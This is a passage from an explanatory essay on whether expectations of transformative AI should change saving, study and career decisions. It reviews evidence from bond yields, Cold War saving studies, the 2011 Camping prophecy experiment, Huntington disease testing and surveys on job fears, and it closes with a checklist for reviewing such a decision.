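where ρ is people's impatience, g is the yearly growth they expect in their spending, γ is risk aversion and h is the yearly chance that money stops mattering. With an impatience of 1%, a risk aversion of 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If people were sure of 30% growth, it would be 31%. A hazard of 5.6% a year, which is what Toby Ord's median implies, would add nearly six percentage points if every such change made money useless.

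Actual rates have been far lower. In the essay that grew into the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish put the American ten-year real rate at 1.6% and noted that Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4% in 2021. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or financial markets were making an enormous mistake.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?" that many estimates of the US natural real interest rate, the level that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Even if the whole increase came from investors who thought money might stop mattering, it would imply that they put the chance of this happening at only about 1% a year, which gives a median wait of nearly 70 years.

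### How bonds moved when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) provides a more direct test using news about AI, and its result is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' theory suggests. It examines US government bond yields, the returns investors earn by holding the bonds, around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields at some maturities fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point and stayed lower for about six weeks.

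To check whether this was luck, they picked random dates in the same years 5,000 times and measured the change in yields around them. In the window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, movements as large as the real ones would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for testing many bonds at once. In a window twice as long, the figure was 13%, which is too high to rule out chance.

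Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by how the Metaculus forecast for general AI moved around each one. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected AI sooner, and did not change significantly around the other 13. In the simplest model, a fall in yields means that investors expect either slower consumption growth or a lower chance of extinction or extreme abundance. Either would be a strange response to news of faster progress. The size of the falls is also odd. If they came entirely from a change in the chance of an extreme outcome, the 30 releases together would have cut that chance by nearly three percentage points a year. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that their estimates may seem surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible.

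Christensen and Rudebusch also found a decline. Each of their four estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in the three-day windows around AI news, so AI news can't explain why the rate rose overall. Their result is only partly independent confirmation of the earlier research, because they used its approach to dating AI news.

### Why the rates are hard to read

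One explanation is that the gains from AI go to people who save. Andrews and Farboodi describe a model by Ricardo Caballero in which AI makes wealthy households wealthier. Because these households save a large share of their gains, demand for safe investments rises and interest rates fall. They also describe a 2026 model by Maresca in which AI shifts wealth towards owners of risky assets, while people who hold safe bonds expect to consume less. This also lowers rates, whereas in his 2025 model competition for wealth raised them substantially. Whether rates rise or fall depends on who gains from AI and what they do with the money.

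Government finances provide another explanation. Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth raises tax revenue far more than spending. They cite official estimates that if productivity growth is a tenth of a percentage point slower for ten years, the US government loses $572 billion in revenue and saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Good news about AI would therefore make government bonds safer, and investors would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi looked for this effect in the price of insurance against a US government default and found no strong pattern, which counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out.

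Decker (2025) objects to the theory itself in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*. Growth can mean better goods as well as more of them. If $100 will buy something in 2040 that no amount of money can buy today, such as a cure for a disease, people have a reason to keep the $100. On his view, falling interest rates and heavy saving could be signs that AGI is coming. Fear of a disaster can also lower rates if people expect to survive it and expect bonds to still pay out afterward, because they will want more bonds.

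Even if interest rates clearly rose, the student couldn't tell which future investors expected. In the first version of *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) show that in their model extinction and limitless abundance affect asset prices identically, because money is useless in both. Share prices are no easier to interpret. Chow and colleagues note that fast growth could push them up or down, because it would raise both companies' profits and the interest rate at which investors discount those profits. Shares are therefore an uncertain protection against losing her job to AI, though they are the most obvious one.

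Interest rates therefore give her little reason to change her survival curve. Low rates are some evidence against a consensus among investors that money will soon be useless. They are very weak evidence about the outcome she fears most, in which money still matters but her skill no longer does.

### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

Few people have yet had time to change a lifetime's saving because of AI, but during the Cold War many believed that a nuclear war might kill them before they could retire. The economist Joel Slemrod suspected that this fear reduced saving. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he compared the American saving rate over time with the amount of press coverage of nuclear war and with the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* think the world is to catastrophe. Private saving was lower when the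 threat seemed greater, but he didn't regard the tests as conclusive.

Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, then compared twenty rich countries, using Gallup polls that asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, the chance of a world war within ten years. For each country, he averaged the share who put the chance at 50% or higher over 1981 to 1984. The United States had the highest share, 54.5%, and nearly the lowest net private saving, 9.6% of income. Across all the countries, a share ten percentage points higher went with a saving rate about 2.5 points lower. The difference rose to 4.1 points when he allowed for income growth, the age of the population, public pensions and how many older men still worked. The published version (Slemrod 1990) covers nineteen countries and gives the same figure.

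The result holds when the United States is excluded, but it depends on giving large countries more weight. When Slemrod counted every country equally, the estimate fell to 2.2 points with a margin of error almost as large, so it could easily be chance. Sweden saved as little as the United States despite far less fear of war. Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey, whose earlier study Slemrod cites, found no consistent relationship in national figures for several advanced countries, though they did find one among individual American savers.

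The 4.1-point estimate is also too large to take literally. The twenty countries saved about 15% of income on average, so if a tenth of the population stopped saving, the national rate would fall by only about 1.5 points. With a normal saving rate of 15% and logarithmic utility, the two-period model predicts that people who come to see a 50% chance that savings won't matter will cut their saving by a little under half. If a tenth of the population did this, the national rate would fall by about 0.7 points. Either the fear was also spreading among people who still put the chance of war below 50%, or countries with more fear had some other difference that reduced saving, such as easier credit.

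Comparing people within one country avoids some of these problems. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. They also planned to save less relative to their current saving. These relationships remained after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

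Such controls can't remove every difference between people. Someone who is generally gloomy about the future may both expect war and save little, and someone who has nothing left at the end of the month may become gloomier about everything. Fear of war also isn't distributed nearly at random, as the results of a genetic test for an inherited disease are. Comparisons over time, between countries and between people mostly point the same way, so some people probably saved less because they were afraid, but these comparisons don't establish how much less.

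The effect also might not carry over to AI. In surveys that Slemrod cites, most Americans took a world war to mean a nuclear one, and as many as 60% thought their chances of surviving it were poor. People who expect to die have no use for a pension, but those who expect to be alive and unemployed have more use for one than before. Two workers with equally strong expectations of transformative AI could therefore respond differently, one by emptying her savings account and the other by doubling what she puts into it.

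## How people act on such expectations, and the errors to check for

National saving rates can't show whether a person who reported a fear to a pollster also acted on it. In May 2011, four economists could test this directly because they had found a group that expected the world to end within weeks.

### Acting as if the date were certain

Harold Camping, the president of a large Christian radio network, announced that on 21 May 2011 God would take the saved to heaven, and that everyone else would face five months of catastrophe before the world ended. If he was right, money would be useless to both groups.

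In *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues asked volunteers outside Camping's Bible study, on two Sundays shortly before that date, to choose between $5 that day and larger sums, up to $500, in four weeks. Each volunteer marked the smallest later sum she would accept. The economists tossed coins to decide whether her choice would count and, if it did, drew a sum at random. If the sum was at least her minimum, she got it four weeks later. If not, she got the $5 at once. She therefore had nothing to gain by misstating her minimum.

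They made the same offer at a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco, whose members also expect Judgment Day but believe that nobody can know the date. The median minimum that the 29 Adventists would accept was $7. Of Camping's 23 followers, 22 refused even $500, and the other wanted at least $200. If the followers were as patient as the Adventists, even a 2% chance that the world would continue should have led them to take the $500.

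The samples were small, and some people at both places refused to take part because the task looked like gambling or like work on the Sabbath. The strictest believers may therefore be missing. The stakes were also low, since ethics rules prevented the economists from offering more than $500. But several followers said they were making larger decisions because of the prophecy, and newspapers described believers emptying bank accounts and closing businesses.

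The Adventists also expected a transformative change, and on average put the chance of Judgment Day in their own lifetimes at about 40%. Spread evenly over forty years, that is a chance of about 0.1% in any four weeks, which would add less than a cent to the $7. So they could take the prospect seriously and still behave normally for the next month.

A student can test herself for false certainty by asking how large a later payment she would accept in place of money today. Suppose she believes that money will be useless by January 2029, and someone credible offers her $100 today or $1,000 then. If she would wait for the $1,000, she thinks there is at least a 10% chance that money will still matter, and her plans should allow for that chance. If no sum would persuade her to wait, she is more certain than any of the forecasters.

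Another warning sign is that believers revise the prediction after its date passes. Two hours after the predicted start, the moderator of an online forum for Camping's followers posted a 6,600-word essay moving the event to midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight came, someone pointed out that the moderator had forgotten daylight saving time. On 23 May Camping announced that judgment had taken place, but spiritually.

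A changed date is a bad sign when people move it only once it has arrived, and each time only as far as they must to keep their belief. Changing a date isn't a bad sign in itself, since AI forecasters do it too. Nikola Jurković pushed his median back nearly two years before it fell due, and he said which of his predictions had been wrong.

### Acting as if there were no risk

*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2011) uses records of 1,001 people at risk of Huntington disease in the United States and Canada, none of whom had taken the genetic test when they joined the study. The laboratory charges $200 to $300 for the test. Over about ten years, roughly 7% of those who were still uncertain took it.

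On average, the others underestimated their risk. Doctors examined them regularly for early signs of the disease. As those signs raised the real chance that they carried the mutation from about a half to near certainty, their own average estimate rose only from about 40% to just over 50%. Among people with unmistakable signs, 11% said there was no chance that they carried it.

People who were uncertain whether they carried the mutation made decisions that were just as optimistic. They retired at the same rate as people who knew they didn't carry it, even when their symptoms put the chance of disease at 90% or more. Known carriers were more than twice as likely to retire in a given period as people who knew they didn't carry the mutation, and were also more likely to report a major change in their finances. But in decisions about pregnancy and recreation, the uncertain people at the highest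 risk behaved somewhat more like known carriers.

Acting like a person with no risk is sometimes right. In the invented degree example, a student who puts the chance of an early change at 50% should stay enrolled, just as she would at zero, because the break-even probability is 76%. The Huntington evidence is more troubling because behaviour hardly changed even when the risk was close to certain, and because people's stated beliefs were also wrong. That evidence is limited, though, because the volunteers were unusually well educated, few knew their status for certain, and "major change in finances" is a vague term.

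Oster and colleagues explain the behaviour with a model in which people enjoy looking forward to a healthy future. People who haven't taken the test can keep that hope, though they make some bad decisions later as a result. A positive test would end the hope. In the fitted model, making the test free raises testing only from 5% to 10%. The model also explains why many people take the test once they already know the answer. In another group of patients, 75% of those who noticed symptoms before being tested went on to have the disease confirmed.

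On this account, the patients aren't making a mistake, because years of hope are worth having. That defence is weaker for a student. A patient can do little about Huntington disease itself, because no treatment slows it, but a student who learns in her second year that firms have stopped hiring from her course can still change subject.

She should therefore look for a fact she could easily find out but has been avoiding. For example, she may have read a dozen essays about superintelligence without asking the careers office how many of last year's graduates found relevant work. It is also a bad sign if she has given the same probability for two years while the evidence has changed a great deal.

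### Giving the same answer whatever the date

Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people respond to the date when experts expect AI to be able to replace workers. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

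*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports in its abstract that reading any of the three forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about losing jobs to technology, but earlier dates generally didn't worry them more than later ones. Support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation didn't change. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing work. In *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (UC Merced, 2025), Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more believable.

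If that explanation is right, ignoring the 2026 date was sensible. Menon and Zhang didn't test how credible people found the forecasts, and reading one short text is unlikely to change what someone thinks about her career. They also didn't ask whether anyone would change a personal plan. A person could keep the same views on basic income but still choose a shorter course.

For anyone in long training, though, the date matters a great deal. The invented degree costs $150,000. Assuming a constant yearly hazard, its extra pay is worth about $59,000 today if the median is 2030 and about $415,000 if it is 2060. A student can ask herself what she would do if she fully believed each date. Some plans are good under both, such as a one-year certificate that pays for itself quickly. But if she would start the same ten-year training either way and can't explain why, she hasn't used the forecasts in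 her decision.

### Changing one belief and leaving the plans alone

Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at personal plans in *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. They surveyed full-time workers in the United States and Japan in May and June 2024. They told some that, according to a well-known study, AI was expected to replace 14% of current jobs, and told others that the figure was 47%. They analysed the answers of 2,399 Americans and 1,726 Japanese.

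Most people hardly changed their forecasts. On the ten-year forecast, 46% of the Americans and 59% of the Japanese gave exactly the same answer as before. On average, people who read a figure ten percentage points above their own forecast raised their forecast by about one point.

Americans who came to expect more replacement also tended to expect weaker demand for their own jobs within a year, but they didn't become more willing to use AI at work or learn about it. In Japan, 75% of those who read the higher figure were willing to use AI at work, compared with 70% of those who read the lower one, but they were no more willing to learn about it. Hiring Lab, which took part in the research, points out that the Japanese had more room to start, since only 31% already used AI privately, compared with 69% of the Americans.

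These results are weak evidence about how beliefs affect plans, because the figures changed people's beliefs so little. Economists usually want the first-stage F, a statistic that measures this, to be at least 10, and here it was between 5.5 and 9.5. The American result on learning rests on only 532 people, because it excludes those who had already started learning. All of these answers are also intentions, and nobody checked whether the Japanese workers went on to use AI.

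Someone may become gloomier about her occupation without changing anything she controls, or change one decision and forget to reconsider the others. She is planning for two different futures if, for example, she has stopped paying into a pension because she expects nothing to be the same in ten years, but is about to begin nine years of medical training.

Our student can find such conflicts by writing down, next to each large commitment, what kind of change it assumes and by when. The probabilities can differ between commitments, as long as she can explain why. She thinks there is only a 22% chance that her degree will reach the end of her career with no change at all, but a 74% chance that her savings will matter, because many changes that would ruin the degree would leave money useful.

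### Following other students

About 70% of American college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects in a 2025 Harvard poll, the Los Angeles Times reports. Courtney Brown, a vice president at the education nonprofit Lumina, says students have always switched majors for many reasons, but she finds it startling that so many now cite AI as the reason.

A student's stated reason for switching may not be the whole reason. Someone who was already struggling with statistics may find it easier to tell a pollster that AI made her switch. Dropping out is easier to count, and it doesn't seem to have become more common. Videos of first-year students quitting have gone viral, but Wise (2026), in *Is College Dropout TikTok Telling the Truth About Gen Z?*, reports that this generation isn't dropping out more than earlier ones did. An average for a whole generation could hide a rise among computer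 science students, and it doesn't count those who change subject and stay.

Videos by students who left make leaving look more common than it is, because students who stay have no reason to make videos about it. If a million new students enrolled and one in a thousand left and posted a video, there would be a thousand videos, but 999,000 students would still be enrolled.

Friends can mislead her in a similar way. Hearsay, for example, seems to have put some medical students off radiology. If five classmates leave after reading the same forecast, she has learned of only one forecast. A classmate who leaves because the firm where she interned has cancelled its graduate scheme does know something new. It therefore helps to ask what the people she is copying know that she doesn't. If she can't defend her decision without mentioning them, she probably hasn't made it independently.

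### Did parents cut their college savings?

News reports can make a change in behavior look larger than it is, as one about American parents did. In *One In Seven American Parents Has Already Slashed College Savings*, Prior (2026) described "a measurable behavioral shift" in which fear of AI was shrinking college savings balances. His evidence was that 15% of parents were setting aside less because they doubted that a degree would be worth its cost.

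The figure comes from Credit Karma's *How AI is reshaping how parents think about their kids’ futures*, which KIRO 7 (2026) had already carried seven months earlier, on 24 April. According to the copy on WSOC-TV, the Harris Poll asked 921 parents of school-age children what they were doing, so the 15% is a share of parents who said they had cut back. It doesn't show how much they cut, and nobody checked their balances.

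Prior also left out that 34% of parents in the same survey said AI had led them to save more overall, to give their children a financial cushion. That is more than twice as many as had cut their college savings. Some parents may belong to both groups, having moved money from a college fund into an account that their child could use for anything. They would still be saving, while reasonably hedging against a degree losing its value.

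Account records would be better evidence than a survey. American families often save for college in tax-free accounts called 529 plans. The College Savings Foundation (2026) reports that these plans held $627.0 billion in 17.3 million accounts in the second quarter of 2026, or about $36,000 per account. But a total for one quarter can't show a rise or fall, and even a series of totals would reflect share prices as well as parents' decisions.

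A survey by the student lender College Ave (2026) found a fall like the one Prior described, but probably because it reached different kinds of families from the previous year's survey. Among parents of current students, those who had saved for college reported an average of $37,897, down from $51,310 a year earlier. That drop is too large to be a change in behaviour. Roughly three-quarters of students at four-year universities are the same people from one year to the next, so if every year group's parents had saved about the same in 2025, the new first-years' parents would have to have saved less than nothing to lower the average that much. College Ave doesn't attribute the fall to AI in any case.

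Parents are more worried about their children's job prospects. Walsh (2026), in *AI Gains Ground as a College-Search Tool for Parents*, reports that 29% of more than 2,500 parents named job prospects after college as a concern, up from 16% two years earlier, while 64% named the cost of tuition. Fidelity (2026), which sells college savings accounts, found that nearly half of parents expect AI to make some jobs obsolete or harder to get, but most still consider higher education worthwhile.

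A parent who read only Prior's headline might conclude that sensible families were already getting out. His article also quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. When a mother asked him whether to save for college for her four- and five-year-olds, he replied, "Probably not." Like Geoffrey Hinton when he gave advice on radiologists, Suleyman was answering a question that depends on much more than AI.

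Our student's mixed forecast, with a two-year delay before AI reaches most occupations, gives a 39% chance that transformative change will not have come by the time the younger child turns 18. Even if Suleyman is probably right, a mother who follows his advice could be fourteen years behind on saving when the first bill arrives. If she saves and he is right, she can usually still spend the money on something else.

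### Treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord identifies another mistake, which is to conclude that because the dates are uncertain, there is no reason to change anything. The mistake is tempting because the dates are in fact uncertain.

Carrying on as before is a choice that can be right or wrong. Someone who says she has no idea when AI will arrive, but starts a long course that is worthwhile only if AI arrives late, is betting on a late arrival. A classmate who drops out because nobody can rule out 2027 makes the same mistake in the other direction, by betting on an early one.

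Even very rough knowledge can settle some decisions, because a more precise forecast wouldn't change them. Suppose our student can say only that there is a 40–70% chance that AI will make her programming degree worthless before she graduates. The whole range is below the 76% needed to justify dropping out, so she shouldn't drop out. Suppose she also thinks that in two-thirds of those cases the other subject she is considering would keep its value. The chance that AI ruins only programming is then 27–47%. That is above the 20% at which switching breaks even, and switching is still better after allowing for the extra year she would waste if AI ruined both subjects.

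If her range were 60–90%, it would include the threshold for dropping out, so she couldn't settle the matter by comparing the two. She could take a smaller step, such as a term of leave, or decide what evidence would put her whole range above or below the threshold.

To check whether she is using uncertainty as an excuse, she can imagine a perfectly reliable forecaster telling her the chance is 10%, and then 90%. If she would act differently in the two cases, her plan depends on the probability, and she can't justify it by saying "we don't know". She has to estimate roughly the probability at which she would change her plan, and whether the chance is above or below it.

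### A checklist for a decision already made

These questions are for someone who has already enrolled, left, switched or stopped saving. She should answer them using what she knew when she made the decision.

1. **What did it need?** Work out the break-even probability. Were you clearly on the right side of it when you decided?
2. **What did you do?** Compare what you tell people with what you have paid for, signed or stopped. If you call the degree pointless but keep paying for it, one of the two needs to change.
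3. **What would change your mind?** Name a piece of evidence, and a sum of money you would accept to bet the other way. If you can't name either, you were acting on certainty.
4. **What haven't you looked up?** Choose the cheapest fact that could prove you wrong and find it this week.
5. **Does the date matter?** Ask whether you would have done the same with a median thirty years later, and why.
6. **Do your other plans agree?** Check the degree, debts, savings and career against one another, and explain any difference in what they assume.
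7. **Whose reasons are these?** Defend the decision without mentioning a friend, a famous person or a headline. If a headline started it, find the original survey or study.
8. **Have you moved the date?** If a review date or a predicted year has passed, write down what you expected, what happened and what you changed as a result.
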